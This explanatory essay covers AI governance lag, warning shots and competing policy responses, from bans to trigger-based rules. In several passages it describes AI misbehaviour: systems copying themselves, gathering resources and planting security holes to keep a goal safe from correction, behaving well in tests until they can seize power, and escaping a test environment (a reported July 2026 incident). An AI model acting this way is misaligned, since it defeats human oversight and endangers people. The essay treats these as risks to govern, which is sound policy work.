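# Governance lag under accelerating AI progress and the role of warning shots

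## What governance lag and warning shots are

Governance lag is the delay between a change in what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and the rules or institutions that deal with it. AI developers release much more capable systems every few months, whereas a major law usually takes years to write and longer to apply. A government that waits for visible harm before it starts to legislate may not have rules ready until long after the harm began, and some harms are irreversible. Acting earlier means relying on forecasts that could be wrong. Many people in AI policy hope that a warning shot will spare governments this choice. A warning shot is an event, harmful or not, that draws attention to a much larger future danger while there is still time to act.

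### Four delays

The word "lag" suggests a single quantity, but four separate delays make it up.

Someone first has to notice the change. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, for about forty years before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that the gases destroy the ozone layer.

People with the power to act then have to agree that the change matters. In the same case, this took roughly another decade, until researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation during that time.

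The next step is making the rule. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. As Tekla Emborg points out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the proposal did not define general-purpose AI, the class of system that ChatGPT made famous a year later, and in the last weeks of talks in December 2023, negotiators were still arguing over how to regulate such systems.

Last, the rule has to take effect. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, by the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011), gives the example of California, which adopted a zero-emission vehicle mandate in 1990 and scheduled it to start with model year 1998. Regulators reviewed the mandate every two years and repeatedly postponed and revised it.

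A remedy for one delay can leave the other three unchanged. Government testing of new AI models would help governments notice dangers sooner, and a quicker parliamentary procedure would speed up rule-making. A warning shot mainly affects the second delay, because it can end an argument about whether a danger is real. Legislators would still have to draft a statute and agencies would still have to hire inspectors, so even a shock that convinced every legislator might not lead to working rules in time.

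### The pacing problem

Technology lawyers were discussing this mismatch, which they call the pacing problem, well before the current generation of AI. In the best-known statement of the problem, Marchant argued that emerging technologies develop ever faster while the legal means of overseeing them are "if anything, slowing down". Legislatures can take up only a few issues in a session, and often take up a technical one only after a crisis. American agencies have to support each new regulation with more and more analysis for it to survive in court, which administrative lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent and take years to decide a case. As a result, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules.

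Marchant's clearest example of an obsolete rule is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to American food law that prohibited any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. At the time, legislators believed carcinogens were rare. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most foods contain traces of such substances. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not fix the clause until 1996. An example from computing involves a shorter delay. When a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged anticompetitive conduct in 2001, it complained that the conduct was six years old and that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

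These cases show that law can trail technology by decades. They are weaker evidence that the gap is growing, since much of the support for that claim consists of anecdotes and statements by experts in various fields that the law has fallen behind their field. Marchant concedes that scholars dispute how far rulemaking has ossified. He also accepts that law can arrive too soon. In 2011 he thought that regulating nanotechnology would probably be premature, because nobody could yet define the technology well or tell where it was going.

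Some of the lag is deliberate. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* explains that regulators like to write a rule only once, so they wait until a technology has taken shape and its risks have appeared in the market. Writing a rule for a product that fails is wasted work, and regulating a useful product too early may stifle it. Waiting made sense when machines took decades to spread, but it is harder to defend when adoption is very fast. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, according to Emborg's Verfassungsblog essay, and ChatGPT took two months.

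Governance lag can in principle be fixed by speeding up the law or slowing down the technology. Marchant set aside the second option because, judging by history, a slowdown is highly unlikely for any technology with large economic or military value. Emborg also focuses on faster law, mainly by letting the European Commission amend parts of the AI Act without a full legislative procedure. But Emborg thinks it is a mistake to dismiss slowing down in all cases, and wants policymakers to work out how an emergency brake on highly capable AI would work in practice.

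### The Collingridge dilemma

A legislature that could pass a law overnight would still need to know what to put in it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this difficulty the centre of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must still be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. A technology can be controlled in its early stages, but not enough is known then about its social consequences to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

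Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution from millions of them or the effects of lead in petrol. Seventy years later everyone could see the effects, but by then other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the point as a tension between knowledge and control, and explains why early knowledge is so poor. A new technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic and social life, and that same process makes the technology harder to control.

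Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, rather than counting on better forecasting. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it at little expense. Keeping several technical options open also makes mistakes easier to correct, because society then does not depend on any one option.

The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) objected in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that making a technology easy to correct takes money and time. Deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge held to be impossible to predict. Croy thought the dilemma was too stark, because most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car of 1990, for example, was far easier to forecast than the petrol car of 1908. That seems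 right, and it makes the dilemma a matter of degree. For AI, the degree depends on the harm. AI-assisted fraud or hacking resembles crimes that police already know, but an AI system that escapes human control has no such precedent, so Collingridge's pessimism about prediction has more force in that case.

### What counts as a warning shot

A warning shot that came early enough would ease the dilemma by providing knowledge while control is still easy. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety to a 2019 essay by the researcher Paul Christiano and describes two uses since then. Some writers apply it to any AI-caused event that inspires concern, while others reserve it for events with disastrous consequences such as mass death. The *Warning shot* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses the narrow sense and requires a global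 catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists several related terms and notes that people use all of them inconsistently. One is "fire alarm", an event that creates common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable. The broad sense of "warning shot" suits policy questions better, because governments most need to know whether anything short of a catastrophe can prompt them to act.

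Broadly, the term "warning shot" covers three kinds of events. One is actual harm, such as an AI-aided attack that cuts off water or power. Harm is hard to ignore, but people can easily blame something other than AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of more capable general AI, mentions a cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026. AI's role in that attack remained unconfirmed.

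Another kind of warning shot is the near miss. AISafety.info describes a hypothetical AI system of human-level intelligence that tries to take over a data centre and fails before it does significant damage. Because such an event does little damage, people can read it either as a narrow escape or as proof that the safeguards work.

The remaining kind is a demonstration, in which a system shows a new capability or misbehaves in a test without endangering anyone. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, writes in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an effective warning shot causes a visceral shock. Her own example is first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation. A demonstration can also shift opinion in unexpected ways. AI Impacts lists the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified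 crops and foods, although the cloning harmed no one and had little to do with either.

Writers also disagree about how much effect an event must have to count as a warning shot. On the loosest view, any rise in concern is enough, and even a persuasive book can count as a warning sign. The person who opened the online discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* set a much higher bar. The event had to change the minds of over half of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, who had until then dismissed existential risk from AI (the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably final). Christiano replied that this was a high bar, that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about worse pandemics, and that by this standard there might never be another warning shot for any existential risk. With a more ordinary bar, Christiano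 expected plenty of them, such as AI "employees" that embezzle funds or assistants that threaten their users. The questioner then granted that a series of smaller events might persuade sceptics as well as one large event. Others have set the bar even higher, calling a warning shot convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development.

Much of the apparent disagreement about the future comes from these definitions. Two people who expect the same events may disagree about whether warning shots happen all the time or will never come, because one sets a low bar for the term and the other a high one. The high-bar definitions have the further drawback of including the political response, which makes "a warning shot would change policy" true by definition. It is cleaner to treat the event and the response separately, as MIRI does in its analysis by asking first whether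 a warning shot will occur and then whether it will lead to effective action.

### The three positions

Three technical terms recur in the argument over timing. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label keeps moving to newer systems, and a rule written around current frontier models is soon out of date. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Developers need it before they can build anything, so it is one of the few things a regulator can measure in advance. AI-assisted research is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of developing better AI. Aza Raskin and Tristan Harris, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, contrast AI with nuclear weapons on this point: "nukes don't make stronger nukes, but AI makes stronger AI". If AI-assisted research speeds up progress, the time available for all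 four delays shrinks.

MIRI is among those who think governments should act before any serious incident. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the same view. It argues that a superintelligence, an AI more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy mistake that alerted its opponents. A disaster that people survived would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and might well lead them to the wrong remedy, such as a race to build AI that defends against pandemics.

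A second position is that governments should prepare now and act on evidence. They would build expertise and legal powers in advance and adopt trigger-based rules, which take effect only when someone observes a specified capability or event. Part of the reasoning, from *Preparing for a warning shot*, is that institutions that will not act on a hypothetical scenario may act on a demonstrated failure, so measures that look politically hopeless today could become open to discussion after an incident.

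The third view is that regulation should develop as experience accumulates. Its supporters share a concern that Marchant and Margan also raise, that early rules rest on guesses and can lock in a poor technical choice. They would address harms as they appear, using existing law where possible.

The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how fast AI is improving, whether AI-assisted research speeds this up, and how quickly a legislature can act when it wants to. People also disagree about whether a warning would come before the point of no return, after which preventive action can no longer avert the harm, and whether people would recognise it. Past disasters offer some guide to how governments respond, but AI developers may have unusual incentives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build human-level AI as a contest in which a disaster harms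 the leader and the follower equally. In the model, a frightening event makes both sides expect greater harm from a disaster, but since they expect that harm whether they lead or follow, it doesn't change their reasons to race. The race continues unless the event also leads to something like legal liability that changes the payoffs. This result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, which is open to doubt.

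The remaining question is whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late. A premature rule may hold back useful technology for years and prove hard to repeal, as the Delaney Clause did, while a late one may come after what it was meant to protect is gone. People who agree on other forecasts can still disagree on this, depending on how likely they think irreversible harms are and how much they would give up to avoid them.

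## The case for acting before an incident

People who want binding limits on AI now argue that if the worst harm is irreversible and governments need years to respond, waiting for proof is safe only if the proof arrives years before the harm. They rarely claim to know when a catastrophe would happen. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, doubts that proof will come that early, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to prohibit superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

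### Irreversible harm

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Apollo 1, whose crew died in a cabin fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line in an atmosphere of pure oxygen. NASA later sent seven Apollo missions to land on the moon, and six landed. Learning this way requires survivors who can diagnose the failure. According to the book, AI developers cannot diagnose their models' failures. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it.

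More capable systems also put survival in doubt. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) describes two ways people might irreversibly lose control. In the first, developers train a system on a reward that only roughly captures what they want, and it learns to pursue a different goal. If it is capable enough, it could protect that goal from interference by copying itself across servers as computer worms do, acquiring money, winning the trust of officials, or planting security holes in the software it writes. In the second, people lose control without any scheming by the AI. Autonomous systems become cheaper and faster than people, so companies and armies that still pay humans to check AI decisions lose out to competitors that don't, and machines take over more and more important roles. In that case, there might be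 no single event to serve as a warning.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, bases its case for a halt mainly on the possibility that AI disempowers people for good. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from AI-aided cyberattacks, engineered diseases or mass surveillance. So the argument from irreversibility is fairly narrow, and gives no special reason to hurry over AI-assisted fraud, for example, where a late law can still help.

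### An invisible deadline

MIRI considers the creation of superintelligence the point of no return. Its essay *The Problem* argues that nobody can predict when this will happen and that a "wait and see" approach is therefore probably not survivable. It also argues that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, because a system with the wrong goals and a good understanding of its situation would behave well until it had a real chance to seize power. Bengio and colleagues argue more cautiously that tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a system that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one.

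Other AI safety researchers dispute that the deadline would arrive suddenly and without warning. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, one critic argued that AI systems roughly as good as humans might exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. Those systems could serve as a warning, and researchers could study them and use them to work on safety. The critic still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. A defender of the essay replied that nobody knows how long such a period would last, and that if one hope for using it well failed, the others probably would too. *Preparing for a warning shot* also treats the assumption that there would be no meaningful warning as weaker than it once was, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

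Even if superintelligence is far off, the chance to prevent it may end sooner. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that a ban is enforceable today because advanced AI needs huge data centres and rare chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and satellites can photograph the data centres. But algorithms and hardware are becoming more efficient, and Miotti thinks that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could be too small to monitor. If that is right, governments would have to act before then, and a warning that came later would be of little use, even if superintelligence were still years away.

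### Warning time and response time

Waiting for proof can therefore work only if the warning time is longer than the response time. Both intervals begin with the evidence that convinces the people with power to act. The warning time ends at the point of no return, and the response time ends when effective restrictions are in force. MIRI's *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* includes a similar requirement, that a warning shot be "timely". The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a government can respond quickly with the wrong measure.

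As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the point of no return is 48 months away, and that after 36 months an AI system escapes from a laboratory in a way that convinces every major government. The warning time is then 12 months. An unprepared government needs 4 months to agree on what to do, 14 to pass a law and negotiate with other countries, and 12 to locate the chips and hire inspectors, or 30 in total. A prepared government has already done most of this and needs 7 months, 4 to agree and 3 to put its plan into effect. In a third case, AI-assisted research brings the point of no return forward by six months.

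| Invented case | Warning time | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared government | 12 months | 30 months | 18 months late |
| Prepared government | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months to spare |
| Prepared government, faster AI progress | 6 months | 7 months | 1 month late |

The unprepared government would have had to start 18 months before it had proof. This is the main reason to act early, and it depends only on the difference between two intervals, not on any particular forecast of AI progress. Bengio and colleagues also favor early action, writing that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon.

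However, the condition alone does not justify a ban, since preparation was enough in the second row. The case for prohibiting now, rather than just starting early, requires believing either that even a prepared government would be too slow, as in the third row, or that convincing proof may never come. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research takes the latter view, saying there is no guarantee of a warning before a calamity. But it also recommends preparation as a fallback if a halt is not yet politically feasible. Governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects, because this could take years.

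### Elmore's case against counting on disasters

The invented example assumed that an incident would convince every government. Holly Elmore argues against this assumption in her essay on warning shots as cavalry. She also thinks it is callous for AI safety campaigners, who are trying to prevent disasters, to hope for one because it would make their work easier.

Her practical argument is that people will not automatically know what caused a disaster. She imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would fall if the patients died. Several thousand people die, but the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update, while one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the public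 debate may turn to end-of-life care instead of AI.

Elmore argues that a warning shot works when people already know what the event would mean, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. ChatGPT had this effect on her because she knew enough about linguistics and computer science to understand what a machine that could converse implied. She left her job in another field and within months founded the campaign group PauseAI US. She writes that most of the change had happened in her head beforehand. She concludes that the benefit of any future incident will depend on how many people have already been persuaded, so campaigners should do the same work whether or not they expect one.

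The book's companion site offers a real case that fits this argument. In August 2025, research that makes viruses more dangerous was still going on largely unhindered around the world, even though the mere possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory might have been expected to end it. The subject had also become more politicised.

Some of Elmore's readers replied that one can hope for a moment of public attention without hoping that anyone gets hurt. They added that people who expect such moments should, for example, keep draft laws ready and save their credibility for those moments. Elmore accepted the practical suggestions. Her evidence is thin, mostly an imagined disaster and a personal experience, but the mechanism is plausible and matters for the warning-time condition. If the public does not understand an incident, the response doesn't begin until enough people agree on what the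 incident meant, which may be much later or never.

### From licensing to prohibition

People who accept this argument propose very different policies. Bengio and colleagues would let frontier development continue under strict conditions. Like makers of aircraft and medical devices, developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Outside auditors would get access from the start of development. Governments would need the power to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt work on them if worrying capabilities appeared.

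The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, wants a halt now to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. Its president, Aguirre (2026), calls for this halt in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, along with licences before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, asks for limits on recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, and for public investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

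Others would slow the whole field. PauseAI argues that frontier development should be paused by default until safety research and regulation catch up. The AI Futures Project, a research group, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The group does not think people can prevent it permanently.

ControlAI wants an outright ban on superintelligence, starting with a domestic prohibition in the United States and leading to a treaty. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes the same sequence for the United Kingdom in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislatures in both countries had bills to ban superintelligence by September 2026. Supporters differ on how long a ban should last.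 Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The US senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban and an immediate pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed of these proposals and the most restrictive. It would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common AI chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict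 research into better training algorithms, and it could last for decades.

Much of the difference between ControlAI and MIRI is in how they define what to forbid. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a ban on developing it has to specify which present-day work counts as development. Miotti's treaty essay leaves this open, which makes the proposal easier to support but harder to enforce. The MIRI draft defines it with numerical thresholds, which would also forbid a great deal of training that would never produce a superintelligence.

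### Does the argument prove too much?

One can imagine almost any new technology causing an irreversible disaster and claim that the deadline for preventing it may be close and invisible. By that reasoning, the absence of incidents never counts as evidence of safety. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for most components of a loss of control. Because regulators have limited resources, overestimating this danger could also lead them to neglect more immediate harms that they can measure.

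Browne's essay has a good reply, drawn from the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. We can dismiss a speculative risk of this kind, then, by showing that it is negligible. Browne argues that nobody has shown this for superintelligence, and that leading AI scientists are saying the opposite.

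Supporters also argue that the risk is too large to ignore. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But those figures are opinions, and the right policy depends heavily on which opinion you accept. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. At that level, almost any restriction is justified. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could still support safety cases and outside audits, which cost relatively little and also help with ordinary harms, but would find it much harder to justify decades without new frontier models.

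### Mistakes that are hard to undo

The training limits in MIRI's draft treaty could well be wrong. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and say they set the limits low for that reason. The limits would also need regular revision, because algorithms improve and a model trained at the same limit in a few years would be more capable than one trained today. Legislatures can take a long time to revise a limit after the science has changed, as happened with the Delaney Clause.

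Bengio and colleagues try to reduce this problem with requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. A more general reply is that people can repeal a mistaken restriction but can't reverse extinction. This is persuasive for a pause of a year or two, but less so for a halt of several decades, which would deprive a generation of AI's benefits. The draft treaty lists the loss of those benefits among its drawbacks.

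A ban could be hard to lift for another reason. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, in criticism reported by Marketing AI Institute, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. He infers that a conditional ban would require an officially approved place to build it, which would give the most powerful technology ever conceived to governments that already control armies and police. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, another page from the book's companion site, argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add little to their power.

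That answers Ball's worry about state power better than his question about proof. *The Problem* itself says that a theory of how to make superintelligence safe can be truly tested only once, on a system that could take over. If so, scientists might never reach the consensus that would end the ban, and a temporary ban could become permanent in practice. MIRI also sees political danger in its plan. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four strategies and rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium under a halt, the same as under today's light regulation. They prefer the halt because they rate its risks of lost control, misuse and war as low.

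### Rivals

A country that restrains its own AI development may fall behind. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that no Western leader will accept this when AI could decide future wars. Supporters of a halt largely agree that acting alone would have this effect. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. Their treaty therefore depends on both countries leading a coalition. It includes inspections, so that neither has to trust the other, as well as sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt projects outside the coalition.

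A further reply, from Miotti, is that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a superintelligence. If nobody can control it, the country that builds it gains nothing and dies with the rest. This argument is sound if the premise is true, but it will affect what governments do only if they believe the premise. A government that thinks its own engineers can keep control will still see an advantage in building one, and will suspect that its rivals do too.

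Miotti concedes that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, but answers that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because several countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty, and Browne, who supports a ban on superintelligence, credits the absence of nuclear disaster to luck as well as statecraft. Such a ban would have to be more reliable than nuclear non-proliferation has been, because its supporters believe a single violation could be fatal.

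## The case for preparing powers now and using them when evidence arrives

In the previous section's invented example, preparation cut a government's response time from 30 months to 7. People who hold the middle position want governments to prepare now to save that time, but to impose burdensome rules only when evidence justifies them. How much time preparation saves depends on whether it covers the slowest steps, and not all of the leading proposals cover them.

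### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), starts from four assumptions. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as farming or industry did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them. A technology with large military uses will eventually come under some government oversight. Competent institutions take years to build. If all four are true, a government that prepares late will probably regulate badly, which would hurt companies as well as the public.

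Winter and Bullock are also wary of early rules. The personal computer made the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping, mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, instead of fixing a number in a statute.

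Most of the proposals concern information and staff. Developers would report test results and security measures confidentially to a federal agency and publish the less sensitive parts. Auditors would later check companies' plans and whether the companies followed them. The law would protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even if their employer had broken no law. Congress would give a firm legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The government would also set security standards to stop foreign spies from stealing models, and recruit a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies. Congress would not broadly preempt, or override, state AI laws until it had decided on federal rules to replace them.

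The essay's boldest claim is that these measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. The best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor dropped. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of the wider programme. The essay calls the programme "radical" because it would have governments be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. It argues that even a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify the expense.

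The claim about cost is convincing for reporting but less so for the other measures. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are a heavier burden than reporting, that badly designed reporting rules could become onerous, and that broad whistleblower protection might help employees leave with trade secrets. They give no cost estimate for the whole package. Political capital is also much scarcer than money. By their count, Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a fight over one AI bill may keep another from passing.

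A larger gap is that they deliberately leave out broad new emergency powers because they fear a government would use them against its opponents. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They think officials abused wartime powers in that dispute to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The fear is reasonable, but a government that adopted their whole programme could know a great deal about a dangerous model and still need a new statute to stop anyone from using it.

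### RAND's Freedom of Action strategy

RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government on defence, reached a similar position from a national security perspective. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy rests on five unknowns, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*: how close the danger is, whether people and very advanced AI can coexist stably, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls can suppress a rival's AI programme.

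Different answers favour different strategies, and RAND describes seven. They include a verified global moratorium, joint development with China, a race left to the market, and, if everything else fails, isolated settlements where some people could survive. Since nobody yet knows the answers, RAND recommends investing now in measures that keep several of these strategies available. For example, a moratorium and joint development both require technology for verifying an agreement. RAND also calls for safety research, better knowledge of who has how much compute, regulators with technical expertise, and "break-glass" plans for emergencies.

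RAND's strategy has broader aims than Winter and Bullock's. It is meant to secure American geopolitical advantage as well as humanity's survival, and these goals may conflict. Some ways of protecting an American lead could make China less willing to accept restraint, which would close off one of the options. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the United States is in practice following the race strategy, and compares this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, sets out a separate strategy that aims to avoid strategic disaster and keep long-term options open without trying to win the race or slow it.

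### How a trigger-based rule works

A government that has prepared its powers must still decide when to use them. A trigger-based rule settles this in advance by specifying a capability, a test for it, a threshold, and a response. Two recent proposals contain most of what an example rule needs.

For example, IFP, an American innovation policy think tank, wants the government to prepare for AI that can do AI research with little human help. Under its proposal, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and act only if they pass a threshold.

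For the test, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests an index that combines many benchmarks, some of them private so that companies cannot easily game them. Outside evaluators could also test models that companies use only internally, because a company could use its best model for research long before releasing it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the test measures the longest research task a model can complete reliably, measured by the hours it would take a skilled person.

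The threshold has to sit below the level that is actually dangerous, because the response takes time to arrive. On software tasks, IFP reports, this kind of measure has been doubling roughly every seven months. Suppose research tasks follow the same trend, and that the danger begins at 400 hours. A government that needs seven months to respond must then act at 200 hours. More generally:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

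The table applies this to the response times from the earlier example and adds a column in which AI-assisted research doubles the rate of progress.

| Response time | Trigger if ability doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (prepared) | 200 hours | 100 hours |
| 30 months (unprepared) | about 20 hours | about 1 hour |

So preparation lets a government wait for much better evidence. The unprepared government would have to restrict AI research when models could manage tasks of about 20 hours, and sceptics could fairly say that nothing alarming had happened yet. The 400-hour figure is the weakest, since nobody knows where the danger begins. If it began at 200 hours, the prepared government would respond seven months late.

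AI Futures Project's best guess for the response is that companies should wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. If each model could help build its successor in three months, this rule would slow progress from four generations a year to one. Companies could still sell the newest model meanwhile, and researchers would have nine months to look for signs that it might sabotage the work on its successor. IFP prefers a gentler response, in which the government gives companies incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or new products.

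Someone also has to decide whether a model has passed the threshold, and someone has to be able to end the restriction. Clark describes a research agenda on pacing, by researchers from several universities and institutes, that sets out what a government would need to settle: how much error is acceptable for the sake of speed, whether a blocked developer must fix the problem or may abandon that line of work, and how officials would distinguish a restriction that has done its job from one that has failed. Without an agreed way to end a restriction, a bad rule could stay in place for decades, as happened with the Delaney Clause.

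### If-then commitments in company policies

Trigger-based rules for AI grew largely out of proposals for what companies should promise. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early example, proposed that developers pause when tests found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky popularised the name "if-then commitments" in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In Karnofsky's version, a developer whose model reaches a specified capability must have specified protections in place or delay the model. Winter and Bullock propose that regulators use the same if-then structure.

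Frontier companies published policies of this kind voluntarily before state laws in California and New York required them to. The companies still largely decide what the policies contain.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much this matters. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the "critical" tier, the highest risk level in its safety policy, until it can build better controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that tier, but OpenAI had not confirmed this a week after disclosing the breach. It did shut down the unreleased model involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI's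 chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

OpenAI therefore did something close to what its policy promised, but outsiders could not tell whether it acted because of the policy or would have felt free to do nothing. A commitment is weak when the company that makes it also sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. A federal bill discussed in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* would change part of this by requiring frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company had followed its own plan and whether its precautions were adequate. However, the draft gives nobody the power to make a company take the auditors' advice.

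### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks only that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They write that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need an option to buy time.

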